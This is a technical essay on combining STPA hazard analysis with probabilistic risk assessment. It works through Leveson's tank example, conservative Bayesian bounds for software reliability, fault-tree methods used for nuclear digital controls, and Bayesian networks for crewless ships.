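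Once the flaw is certain, only the trigger frequency remains in the formula. For the tank, valve 1 sticks on 3 in 10,000 commands, a hardware failure rate of the kind Leveson accepts. Finding a design flaw can therefore make its contribution to an accident easier to quantify, because the probability that the flaw exists no longer depends on opinion.

Estimating the risk after a repair again requires some judgement. Suppose the designers add a sensor for the real position of valve 1, and an engineer is 95 per cent confident that the new design reports it correctly. If a failed repair would leave things as they were, the probability of a false report on a command falls from 3 in 10,000 to 0.05 × 0.0003, or 1.5 in 100,000. The systems-theoretic response is to analyse the new design as well, since the sensor adds a feedback path that could go wrong in new ways. That is better than settling for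 95 per cent if the team can check what the engineer is unsure about. But more analysis may not remove doubt about how the sensor will hold up after ten years in the plant, and the engineer can express that remaining doubt as a probability.

Flaws that nobody has found are harder to deal with. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, Wortman and Kee (2022) argue that nobody can calculate the probability of failures from such flaws, even though both hold that probability is the only viable theory of uncertainty. An analyst can calculate only with events that can be described using the information available at the time, so calculations leave out failures through undiscovered mechanisms. Wortman and Kee conclude that quantitative risk analysis always produces optimistic estimates.

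Their example is the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant where one reactor shut down unexpectedly from full power in December 1995. Three of its 57 control rods stopped slightly above the bottom of the core. The rods had passed a drop test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that radiation was making fuel assemblies of a new design prone to buckling, which nobody had known to be a problem in reactors of that type. The rods still worked because the designers had allowed a margin of safety.

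The argument rules out a probability for any one unknown mechanism, but people can still hold a belief about whether unknown mechanisms exist, and track records can inform that belief. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, defend PRA but accept that it misses "unknown unknowns". They point out that the first few flights of a new type of launch vehicle are relatively risky because its designers missed or underrated some causes of failure, and that vehicles tend to improve as engineers learn. Analysts can fit a curve to the record of successes and failures without listing the causes.

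A new rocket has a real chance of one or more failures in its first several flights, unless it is unlike its predecessors. This rough prediction supports a probability for the system as a whole. An analyst cannot divide that probability among STPA's findings, because it concerns what STPA did not find.

### Where the beliefs come from

Paté-Cornell lists operating records, data on similar equipment, tests, engineering models and expert opinion as sources for a probability like the engineer's 0.1. She calls expert opinion essential but controversial. Some experts are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and some skew their estimates towards the decision they want. She would consult several experts, each only on the parts of an analysis where they have real experience. If they disagree, the analyst can weight each opinion by the expert's credibility, or bring the experts together to compare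 their evidence and reasoning.

Risk analysts call the organised collection of such opinions expert elicitation. The NRC's *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) used three rounds of it to estimate how likely nuclear protection software is to fail. Experts in software quality first helped choose which features of a development process matter, such as how well a team tests its work. They then estimated how strongly those features affect the number of faults left in a program. In the last round, people who knew two trial systems judged how well the developers of each had worked. The researchers also revised some estimates using published data.

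It is hard to judge whether the answers are right. An advisory subcommittee of the NRC was sceptical of this approach because the experts might be biased and because it is hard to derive a failure rate from the density of faults in a program. Two programs with ten faults each may fail at very different rates if one program's faults have common triggers and the other's have rare ones. The NRC warns that the results do not necessarily represent the actual quality and safety of the two systems, because data were limited.

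Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, argues that an expert's intuition about a probability can be trusted only if the expert has seen a large and fair sample of similar problems, learned the correct answers, and had evidence that bears on those answers. A chess player gets feedback from wins and losses, but an engineer who says that a product will fail less than once in a billion hours would need to have seen similar products achieve that rate, and hardly anyone has. Strigini gives more credit to an expert who says that a system will not be as reliable as required, since that expert may well have watched similar projects fail.

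Strigini thinks experts are probably fairly reliable at finding errors in a design, because they recognise the signs of trouble, though they can overlook a kind of flaw they have not met before. He suggests that a more systematic analysis may help with that, and STPA is one. His account therefore favours asking experts what could go wrong over asking them how often it will, which is close to Leveson's view. But it still allows the use of an expert's probability if the person using it has examined how the expert arrived at it. The psychological evidence is also mixed, and Strigini acknowledges that his selection of it leans towards the pessimists.

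### Claiming less than one believes

One response to doubtful judgement is to claim less than the expert believes. Engineers did this informally in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with a software-based protection system. The system was originally required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system, and a review found that the plant would be safe enough if the software failed on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The regulators accepted the lower claim, and later testing supported it.

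At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true. Nobody stated how confident they were, or how confident the regulators needed to be.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of working out when such reasoning holds. The expert makes a claim, y, about the highest probability of failure on a demand, and states a doubt, x, that the claim is wrong. The expert need not say anything else. The method then assumes the worst that is consistent with these two numbers. If the claim is right, the program fails with probability exactly y. If the claim is wrong, the program fails every time. So

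P(failure on a demand) ≤ y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

An expert's doubt about a claim counts as much as the claimed probability of failure, and in practice the doubt is usually far larger. An expert who is 99 per cent confident that a program fails on no more than 5 demands in 10,000 can safely claim only a failure probability of 0.0105 per demand, about 1 in 95. To support a safe claim of 1 in 1,000 with a belief that the probability is no more than 1 in 10,000, as at Sizewell, the expert must be 99.91 per cent confident in that belief. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too severe to be useful in practice at this stage.

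Experience of successful operation helps quickly, because a program that fails every time cannot get through even one demand. The worst case becomes a program with some failure probability z, high enough to do harm but low enough to have plausibly survived the demands so far. After n demands without a failure, the bound is

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] ÷ [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

where z takes the value that makes the result as large as possible. With the same expert and 50 successes, the bound falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057, close to the original claim of 0.0005. Testing alone would need thousands of successes to support a figure like that.

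Fewer tests are needed because of the expert's prior confidence. Fifty successes are strong evidence against a failure rate of one demand in ten, but they hardly distinguish a rate of 5 in 10,000 from one of 20 in 10,000. If the expert's 99 per cent is too high, the resulting confidence in the bound will be too high as well. The method avoids assuming more than the expert stated, but it does not correct for the expert's overconfidence.

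The systems-theoretic objection concerns what counts as a success. The calculation assumes that the demands represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. Testers usually judge a program by its specification. If the tank's specification requires the display to show "open" once the software has sent the command, the false report will pass every test, and the bound will keep falling as the successes accumulate. Bishop and colleagues state both assumptions and note that doubt about them is hard to quantify. STPA can help because it involves questioning the specification, which can show testers what to count as a failure.

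### The chance that a program is perfect

However many successes the expert sees, the bound never falls below y. Bishop and colleagues accept that most people would find this too cautious, and their solution is to let the expert give a probability of perfection. This is the degree of belief, written here as θ, that the program has no faults at all and so will never fail. Before any operation, the bound becomes

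P(failure on a demand) ≤ x + y − xy − θy

After n successes, a cautious value for the belief that the program is perfect is

P(perfect, given n successes) = θ ÷ [θ + (1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − θ) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

This rises towards 1 as the successes accumulate, even if θ was small at first, and the bound on failure falls towards zero. If the expert from the earlier example also has a degree of belief of 0.9 that the program is perfect, 50 successes lower the bound to about 0.00012 instead of 0.00057.

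A probability of perfection also suits the evidence that developers produce. Rushby observes that regulators state requirements as failure rates, whereas verification aims to show that a program is correct, so it is not obvious how more verification leads to a lower rate. Bishop and colleagues think that experts can reason more comfortably about perfection than about failure rates. An expert may judge that a simple program backed by a mathematical proof has a fair chance of being completely correct. It is much harder to justify believing that a program too complex to be free of faults will still fail extremely rarely.

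Littlewood and Rushby use the idea for a system with two different channels, one complex and one simple enough that it may be perfect. The NRC's 2011 review of software reliability methods describes their approach. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if the simple one is imperfect. If its imperfection is independent of whether the complex one fails on that demand, then

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

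If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the simple one is imperfect, both fail on at most 1 demand in a million. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, unlike with two identical channels, as long as the channels have no fault in common. Littlewood and Rushby leave the probability of a common fault to a separate judgement.

Leveson's accident examples show how much can depend on that judgement. Two teams working from the same mistaken requirement may build the same flaw into very different programs. A proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is safe. The computer on the Mars Polar Lander did what its specification required, so verifiers could in principle have proved it perfect in that sense. The NRC's 2011 review counts faults from wrong or incomplete requirements as causes of software failure.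 An expert who adopts that definition needs evidence about the requirements before giving a high θ, and a careful STPA would provide some.

### Two panels on software in PRA

The National Research Council's committee on digital controls in nuclear plants, whose members included Leveson, spent much of its effort on whether probabilistic methods apply to software. Some engineers held that software does not fail, because nothing in it changes physically when it gives a wrong result. Others held that a program either works or does not, so its reliability is 0 or 1.

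The committee pointed out that leaving software out of a fault tree in effect assumes that it never fails. A General Electric representative told the committee that the company's analysis of a new reactor did not explicitly include software failures and relied on quality assurance to deal with them. Westinghouse's analysis of the AP600 reactor assigned 1.1 failures per 100,000 demands to any one software module and 1.2 per million to failures common to all the modules. The committee also mentioned the option of giving software failure a probability of 1 and designing the plant to survive it. That option resembles STPA's rule of keeping an unsafe control action on the list whatever safeguards exist.

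The National Research Council committee acknowledged the controversy but agreed that analysts can use a software failure probability in a PRA to find out how much digital failures matter relative to everything else, and that including software is better than ignoring it. It also concluded that giving software such a probability is "not substantially different" from giving one to many other rare events, and that valid random testing and expert judgement can supply bounds. A footnote records, without reasons, that Leveson did not concur with this second conclusion. No similar note appears beside the conclusion that software belongs in a PRA, so her recorded dissent is about treating software like other rare events, which fits her later arguments.

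A systems theorist could reply that a total that leaves out software is still a valid measure of the contribution from hardware failures. But PRA was already central to safety analysis in the industry the committee was addressing, and the committee thought abandoning it was impractical.

In 2008 the NRC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to convene specialists in software reliability and PRA from around the world and establish a "philosophical basis" for including software failures in models of digital systems. The panel's 2009 statement begins, "Software failure is basically a deterministic process." It adds that people describe this process with probabilities because they know too little to account for all its variables. The panel agreed that software fails, that analysts can treat its failures probabilistically, that failure rates and probabilities for software are meaningful, and that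 models of digital systems can include them.

The panel thus grants Leveson and Thomas's premise that a program is not random and treats the probability as a description of what the analyst knows. This is a sound reply to the claim that no such probability exists, but it doesn't address the claim that nobody can estimate one accurately, which has some support from the NRC's own research. According to the 2011 review, a digital reactor protection system should be at least as reliable as the analogue system it replaces, which means failing on no more than roughly 1 demand in 100,000, and the available methods are unlikely to be able to demonstrate this with confidence. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, still find the reliability of these systems difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is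 limited and people do not classify the failures consistently.

### Using an uncertain number

Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, answers critics who say that analysts cannot calculate realistic probabilities. He replies that the systems being assessed are highly reliable, so there are few failures to count, and that analysts know how much they rely on expert judgement. The uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does the analysis, and he thinks stating it leads to better decisions. He insists on independent expert review of every assessment, and says that experienced analysts become more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

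His best example concerns the power units that drive the Space Shuttle's hydraulics. Engineers using a traditional method without probabilities had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A quantitative assessment attributed 99 per cent of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to just 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list. Probabilities can therefore rank scenarios that lead to the same loss, which severity cannot do. A systems theorist would reply that the 99 per cent covers only the scenarios in the model, and that the two omissions are failings of the older method, not of STPA. Both replies are fair, but neither helps an engineer choose among the 106 scenarios.

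Paté-Cornell makes the related argument that analysis without numbers does not allow rational comparison of risks and generally fails to account for dependencies between events. STPA is an exception to the second complaint, since it shows the link between the tank's two valves without any calculation. It does not show how much the link matters, because that requires a failure rate for the valve.

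Apostolakis wants such results to inform decisions, never to settle them alone. Traditional requirements, such as safety margins and backup systems, still apply whatever the results. He also acknowledges that the assessments of his day handled several things badly or not at all: operators' actions during an accident, especially those that make things worse; software failures; design and manufacturing errors; and safety culture. He says researchers were trying to understand how software could fail, not to quantify how often, and he credits analysts for not rushing to use models that assign it failure rates based on dubious assumptions.

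## Putting STPA findings into fault trees

Nuclear plants are replacing their analogue controls with digital ones. Their existing fault trees cover equipment failures and operator errors, and several research groups now use STPA to find events to add for the digital controls. The groups differ on whether these events should have probabilities.

### The tank in figures

Suppose each valve on Leveson's tank fails to open in 1 emergency in 1,000, and there are no other causes of an explosion. The original fault tree treats the valves as independent, so it puts the probability of an explosion in an emergency at 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

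If the software contains the false report and the operator always believes it, the probability rises to 1 in 1,000.

An analyst can add this to the tree. The explosion now occurs if both valves fail, or if valve 1 fails and the software has the flaw. Each of these combinations is a cut set, a group of events that together are enough to cause the event at the top. If the engineer has a degree of belief of 0.1 that the flaw is present, then

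P(explosion in an emergency) = 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0001

This is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure from the original tree.

The new box should contain the probability of a false report given that valve 1 has already stuck, which is 1 if the flaw is present. STPA's scenario includes that condition, but a short label such as "false report" leaves it out, so an analyst could easily enter the overall frequency of false reports instead. That frequency is 1 in 1,000 emergencies, because a false report follows whenever valve 1 sticks. Multiplying it by the failure probability of valve 1 would give 1 in a million, and the flaw would seem no worse than a second faulty valve.

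### Trees without probabilities

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed a combined method called HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems). The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, sponsored the work. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) presents HAZCADS as a way to find the digital equipment that most needs protection from cyberattack.

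In HAZCADS, the analysts first collect the plant's drawings and hazard data. They carry out the first three steps of STPA, ending with a list of unsafe control actions, and build an ordinary fault tree of equipment failures. They insert the unsafe control actions into the tree as "undeveloped events", the usual term for events whose causes the analyst has not yet worked out. They then solve the tree for its cut sets and sort these by type. The loss scenarios, which would supply the causes of the unsafe control actions, come later. Williams and Clark state that HAZCADS does not quantify the cut sets.

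They tried the method on an imaginary but realistic feedwater system, which removes heat from a reactor through two steam generators. The ordinary tree had 36 cut sets, and the new one had 256. These were the original 36, another 120 that combined equipment failures with unsafe control actions, and 100 that contained only unsafe control actions, meaning the plant could lose its feedwater without any equipment breaking. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so the plant could concentrate its security budget on the other ten, at least for this hazard.

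A second trial does use a number. In *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, Williams and Clark examined how the cooling tank could drain in a laboratory water loop that also had a pump and a valve. The tree grew from 7 events to 30 and had 176 cut sets. To sort these, they gave every unsafe control action a value of 1 in the fault tree software. The values in a cut set are multiplied, so a set containing only unsafe control actions has a result of 1, and a lower result means the set includes an equipment failure. The 1 is used only for sorting and is not an estimate of how often anything happens. The sorting showed that either the operators' computer or a network switch could drain the tank without any other component misbehaving.

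A probability of 1 can also help engineers decide how much protection a system needs. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry association, published in 2021. The analyst uses STPA to identify unsafe control actions, assigns a probability of 1 to a shared software fault disabling an entire safety system, and calculates how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The increase determines how much the engineers must reduce the risk, and they use STPA's loss scenarios to work out how. Bao and colleagues say that most STPA-based methods for these systems also add software failures to a tree without calculating their probabilities.

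For the tank, the analyst would assume that the flaw is present, which gives one explosion in 1,000 emergencies. If emergencies occur once in ten years, there would be one explosion in 10,000 years. An owner who will tolerate only one in a million years must reduce the risk from the flaw by a factor of 100. Nobody has to estimate how likely the flaw is, because the calculation uses only the frequency of emergencies and the failure rate of a valve.

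However, giving an event a value of 1 is conservative only for that event. Suppose the analyst makes what looks like the worst-case assumption, that the computer never opens valve 1, and leaves the rest of the original tree unchanged. The tree then gives 1 explosion in 1,000 emergencies, which is how often valve 2 fails. But if the computer also reports valve 1 as open, the operator never tries valve 2, and the tank explodes in every emergency, 1,000 times as often as the tree indicates.

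### Adding the duplicates

Idaho National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, builds on HAZCADS but also estimates probabilities. Bao and colleagues argue that without these estimates, plants have to treat every common-cause software failure as serious and fix it by adding different equipment. This is expensive, and some of these failures hardly affect the chance of core damage. They also argue that assuming software always fails makes a digital upgrade look less safe than it is.

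The laboratory's hazard analysis is called RESHA (redundancy-guided systems-theoretic hazard analysis). STPA works best early in a design, before engineers have added backups, and its diagrams often omit duplicate parts until late in the analysis. A reactor's protection system consists largely of duplicates, so an analyst needs to know which of them could fail together. Shorthill, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstration of Integrated Hazard Analysis for Digital Reactor Trip Systems*, set out seven steps:

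1. Draw the hardware and software in detail.
2. Build a fault tree of the hardware failures.
3. Draw a control structure that includes the duplicates, and use it to find unsafe control actions.
4. Add to the tree the unsafe control actions that could cause its top event.
5. Where duplicates share an unsafe control action, add an event in which they all do it together.
6. Solve the tree and look for single points of failure, which are events that are enough on their own.
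7. Look for the causes of the critical failures and ways to remove them.

None of these steps requires a probability. Shorthill and colleagues applied them to a digital reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down by dropping control rods into the core. When the model included every backup, the system failed only if at least four events coincided. When it included only one automatic way of tripping the reactor, the system had 13 single points of failure, most of them software failures common to all copies of a processor. These counts alone showed how much the design depended on its other means of shutdown.

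### One estimate and its inputs

Probabilities are assigned after the seven steps. For software with little test data, the laboratory uses a method named BAHAMAS. *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) applies it to one of those single points of failure. The trip system has eight bistable processors, which compare sensor readings with fixed limits and send a trip signal if a reading crosses its limit. The unsafe control action is that they send no trip signal when the reactor needs to shut down.

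The estimate starts from worldwide operating experience, in which nuclear safety software had met 4,457 demands without a failure. The researchers combined this record with a prior distribution, their assumption before seeing the record about how likely different failure rates were. They set its peak at 100 failures per million demands because that is the most the top grade in an international safety standard allows. This gave an average of 204 failures per million demands for nuclear safety software in general.

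This figure depends more on the record than the choice of peak might suggest. If the researchers had treated all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, they would have got 1 ÷ 4,459, or 224 per million. Both figures are roughly what 4,457 successes can support, and neither depends on anything about the trip system.

The researchers then estimated the chance that the software contains a fault. They assumed that faults come from human error during development, and took error rates from a 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants. For tasks such as defining the software's purpose, they used 1 in 10,000, the handbook's error rate for a team diagnosing an abnormal event in a reactor within an hour. The handbook had no suitable entry for tasks such as writing technical specifications, so they combined its default rates for leaving something out and for doing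 something wrong, which gave about 6 in 1,000.

They allowed for reviewers catching some of the errors, and assumed that each processor had four parts with software in them. This gave a 1.03 per cent chance of a fault in typical safety software and a 0.943 per cent chance in the trip system's software. Finally, they scaled the general failure rate by the ratio of the two:

204 per million × 0.943 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 187 per million

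Only the ratio matters, so the answer would hardly change if all the error rates were ten times too high. The ratio is below 1 because the researchers, who had no actual software to examine, assumed that some of its reviewers were more independent of the people they checked than reviewers usually are. That assumption is why the detailed study of human error lowers the estimate by 8 per cent.

The calculation has the same form as the Bayesian formula for a possible flaw. Here, the chance that a demand triggers the flaw is about 2 per cent. The researchers got this figure by dividing 204 per million by 1.03 per cent, without observing faulty programs meeting their triggers.

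STPA identified the event, but its account of when and why it would happen had almost no effect on the probability. In later work, Bao and colleagues give the same 187 per million to the logic processors, which do a different job, because they lack the details to distinguish the two.

### The shared part of the estimate

The failure of one bistable processor cannot disable the trip system, so the researchers need to know how much of the 187 per million comes from failures that affect all eight. They estimate this by multiplying the total by a fraction called a beta factor, which they have chosen in three ways.

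In 2020 they took it from published values for safety systems. *Quantitative Risk Analysis of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Bao, Shorthill and colleagues, 2021) scored the design on eight defences against shared failures, including separation, testing and safety culture. The scoring table was made for hardware, and they adapted it for software in 2022.

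| Year | Source of the fraction | Fraction | All eight fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Published values for safety systems | 0.05 | 9.3 |
| 2021 | Scores on eight defences, with weights for hardware | 0.045 | 8.5 |
| 2022 | Scores on the same defences, with weights for software | 0.429 | 80 |

The estimate rose more than ninefold from 2021 to 2022, although the total for one processor stayed the same. The change was probably an improvement, since identical programs share their flaws and the earlier, lower fractions treated the programs much like separate pieces of hardware. But the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers judge the weights, even after they have settled the failure rate.

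Bao and colleagues put the 2022 figures into the full tree and got 1.27 failures to trip per million demands, compared with 4.29 for the analogue system in their standard plant model. Over 95 per cent of the 1.27 comes from control rods that fail to drop for a shared mechanical reason, and software contributes very little. Software would contribute even less with the 2021 fraction, so that conclusion holds whichever of the two is right.

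It depends more on the backups, which include an operator who can shut down the reactor by hand. If a software fault also misled the operator, as at the tank, the analyst could not treat the operator's failure as a separate event. For a related safety system, Bao and colleagues leave a fault tree of display failures and operator errors to future work.

### The backup cooling at Loviisa

*Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) compared STPA with an existing risk model at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The system studied was the backup cooling for the spent fuel pool, which staff also use during refuelling. If the main cooling fails, the pool water eventually boils, and the backup system pumps in water to replace what is lost. This water can come from an emergency tank, a sump or an outside source such as a fire engine. The system has almost no automation,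 so operators start the pump and set the valves themselves.

The existing model contained 40 ways that 27 components could fail, and four operator errors. STPA found all of them. Koivisto reports no important failure that the model had missed, but STPA gave a fuller account of the human errors. For example, an operator might connect the pump to an empty tank because the instructions are wrong, or because the operator follows the wrong procedure or misunderstands the situation. In another scenario, the operator makes the right connection but there is air in the pipe. During a severe accident, nobody can reach the valve that would release the air, and it wrecks the pump.

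Analysts can assign a probability to every component failure and operator error in the existing model. One operator error, with a single probability, covers both failing to recognise that the system is needed and failing to operate it. Koivisto does not give probabilities to the STPA scenarios that could replace it. These scenarios might help analysts estimate human error more accurately, which would be useful because human error is a major source of uncertainty in Loviisa's results. But the plant keeps its model of human error simple so that it is easier to maintain. Dividing one operator error into five scenarios would also require five probabilities, probably with less evidence for each.

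Koivisto notes that the number of scenarios depends heavily on how far the analyst combines similar causes. This would affect any ranking by probability. A broad scenario such as "the operator connects the wrong source" could rank above a pump failure, even if each of the three narrower scenarios it combines would rank below the pump failure.

Koivisto concludes that STPA's benefits for PRA do not justify the extra work in this case, and that a conventional list of component failures is probably more efficient for finding single breakdowns. The experts who discussed the results found the control diagram the most useful part, because it combined information from many documents in one picture. Koivisto acknowledges that a more complex system might have shown STPA's advantages better. The system studied had few of the software-based controls that Leveson worries about most.

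### What a tree keeps and what it loses

A fault tree can keep STPA's findings about which combinations of events are enough to cause an accident. Williams and Clark used these combinations to find that feedwater could fail without broken equipment, and the second cut set for the tank shows that valve 2 is a poor backup. The tree keeps less of STPA's information about time, feedback and what the controllers believe.

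Events in an ordinary fault tree either happen or do not. RESHA includes events in which a signal comes too late, but not how late it comes. Suppose the tank explodes 60 seconds after the pressure alarm unless a valve opens. The computer takes 25 seconds to try valve 1, and the operator needs another 40 to see that valve 1 has stuck and open valve 2. Either delay would be harmless alone, but together they take 65 seconds. A tree with separate boxes for a late computer and a late operator does not show that the combined delay is too long unless the analyst has already added up the times.

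Delays are also hard to quantify. The 2020 estimate for the bistable processors leaves out wrong trip limits, because these would be more likely to delay a shutdown or cause a needless one than to prevent one. This is reasonable for an event defined as sending no signal. But a full treatment of delays would have to consider 177,147 combinations, because each of the 11 limits could be correct, too high or too low. Bao and colleagues suggest reducing these to three: all correct, all too high or all too low.

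A fault tree that contains only unsafe control actions can also miss the feedback behind them. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Mechanism Traceability and Application in Human System Interface*, say that HAZCADS and similar methods focus on commands and neglect feedback. They add "unsafe information flows" to the tree, meaning readings that are missing, unexpected, badly timed or wrong. In one of their examples, a shared software fault makes the temperature readings too low in both halves of a reactor's display system, so the operator does not know how hot the reactor is and does not shut it down.

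This would add the false report at the tank to the tree. But Chen and colleagues assume that bad information always leads to an unsafe action, whereas a real operator may notice that the pressure is still rising and open valve 2. Chen and colleagues also do not give the new events probabilities. To do so, an analyst would need to know how often operators recognize a false reading, which depends on what other information they have and how much time they have.

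A fault tree can include a controller's action but omit the mistaken belief that caused it. Williams and Clark describe a controller that shuts a reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit. Operators expect and accept this pressure during start-up, but the controller shuts the reactor down anyway. In the tree, this appears as an unneeded shutdown command, which a broken pressure sensor could also cause. A better sensor would fix the sensor problem, but correcting the controller's mistaken belief requires software that takes start-up into account. The analyst has to go back to the loss scenario to find out which repair is needed.

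In reply to Leveson's criticism of PRA, Koivisto argues that the frequency of an accident is often not the most interesting result. Analysts also calculate importance measures, which show how much each event affects the total. Plant owners can use these to spend a limited budget where it reduces risk most, which is especially useful for old plants, where they cannot fix everything.

The tank example gives this reply some support. The table gives the reduction in the probability of an explosion from removing the false report and from fitting a valve 2 that never fails.

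| Belief that the flaw is present | Probability of an explosion in an emergency | Reduction from removing the flaw | Reduction from a perfect valve 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 50% | 50% |

Two engineers whose beliefs are 0.1 and 0.01 would get risk estimates that differ by almost a factor of ten, but both would repair the software first. The choice becomes difficult only when the belief falls to about 0.001. An importance measure can therefore be useful even when it rests on a poor probability estimate, provided that the event is in the tree. The original tree omitted the event, so the same calculation would have shown that a perfect valve 2 removes the entire risk.

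## Building Bayesian networks from loss scenarios

Unlike an ordinary fault tree, a Bayesian network can represent causes that make an event more likely without guaranteeing it, such as a tired operator, a confusing display or bad weather. STPA's loss scenarios contain many such causes. Several research groups have therefore turned the scenarios into networks, mostly for uncrewed ships.

Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, set out the basic recipe. After an ordinary STPA, the analyst builds the network backwards from the hazard:

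1. The hazard becomes the last node, and the unsafe control actions become its parents.
2. Each loss scenario becomes a parent of the unsafe control action it explains.
3. The causes in each scenario become parents of that scenario. A cause that appears in several scenarios gets one node with several arrows.
4. The analyst lists the states each node can be in and fills in its table of probabilities.
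5. If the network will run while the ship sails, the analyst decides which nodes can receive live data.

Utne and colleagues developed the method because analysts had no systematic way to choose the nodes of a risk network. Analysts usually relied on their own judgement or on accident reports, and crewless ships have had hardly any accidents. Building the network from STPA results gives analysts a documented reason for every arrow.

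### A network for the tank

Suppose valve 1 on Leveson's tank has stuck in an emergency, so the operator needs to open valve 2. Two things might prevent this. The software may falsely report valve 1 as open, which has a probability of 0.1, or another emergency may be occupying the operator, which has a probability of 0.2. These are the parents of a third node, "operator leaves valve 2 shut". Its table might look like this:

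| False report | Other emergency | Probability that valve 2 stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | No | 0.70 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

The 0.70 allows for an operator who notices that the pressure is still rising and opens valve 2 despite the report. If the two causes are independent, the probability that valve 2 stays shut is

(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.20) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.70) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.118

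The analyst can also calculate backwards from the outcome to its causes. The two terms with a false report add up to 0.075, so if valve 2 stayed shut, the probability that there was a false report is 0.075 ÷ 0.118, or about 63 per cent. For the other emergency it is about 47 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both causes can be present. The false report is the larger contributor, although it was initially only half as likely as the other emergency.

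If the control room knows that another emergency is under way, the probability that valve 2 stays shut rises from 0.118 to 0.275.

### Where the numbers came from

Utne and colleagues applied the method to the guidance system of a crewless ship, which changes the ship's route to avoid obstacles. They analysed one unsafe control action, giving the ship a new route that would take it too close to an obstacle, and seven scenarios for it. In one, another vessel turns unexpectedly. In another, the system misclassifies an iceberg as a cargo ship and predicts that it will give way. The network has 26 nodes, including traffic density, visibility and the ship's speed. They wanted to show how to derive the network's structure, so they left the probability tables empty and did no sensitivity test or validation.

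Chaal, BahooToroody and colleagues (2022) at Aalto University in Finland did fill in the tables. *Towards system-theoretic risk assessment for future ships* analyses a seawater cooling system that runs without a crew, where the hazard is seawater flow dropping below a safe limit. The network has 37 nodes: seven unsafe control actions, nine scenarios, 16 possible safety measures, three losses, the hazard and an overall level of risk. Failure rates came from handbooks and earlier publications, and the effects of the safety measures came from expert opinion and operating data.

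The researchers converted each hourly failure rate, λ, into a probability of failure within a year:

P = 1 − e^(−8,760λ)

This formula suits parts that fail randomly at a constant rate, but Chaal and colleagues also used it for software, with a handbook rate of one error per 100,000 hours, which gives a probability of 0.084 a year. All three software scenarios start from this figure, even though in one the controller misinterprets a correct reading and in another it closes valves during normal operation. Leveson's objection to failure rates for programs applies here, because the rate does not depend on what the flaw is or how often its trigger occurs. The network has no separate nodes for the flaw and its trigger, although it could have included them.

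The other Aalto network is about remote pilotage, in which a pilot guides a ship through difficult waters from shore rather than on board. *Risk analysis methodology using STPA-based Bayesian network* (Basnet, BahooToroody and colleagues, 2023) identifies 23 unsafe control actions and 279 scenarios, which it groups into 33 causes. The network has 74 nodes, including those for hazards, accidents and losses and five added to simplify the tables.

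Ten of the 33 causes are equipment failures, and their probabilities came from a year of records of conventional pilotage in Finland. The same records showed how often each hazard led to an accident. Thirteen years of official accident investigations showed how often accidents led to deaths, injuries and other losses. Experts, all from a project developing remote pilotage, estimated the other 23 causes by choosing from four levels of frequency, ranging from once in 500 piloted ships to once in 10. These causes include fatigue, missing procedures, language problems and lack of trust between pilot and crew. Leveson complains that risk assessments often omit causes like these.

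Engineers have also applied the recipe to the propulsion system of a hydrogen-electric aircraft at the concept stage. Their network has 52 initial causes, and all the starting probabilities came from five experts, each with at least ten years' experience. The experts gave each cause a score from 0.1 to 0.9, or answered "don't know". The engineers combined the scores using Dempster-Shafer evidence theory. In this theory, each expert's total belief of 1 is divided among the possible answers, and some of it can be left uncommitted. The standard rule multiplies the experts' beliefs together, discards the products of contradictory beliefs and rescales the rest.

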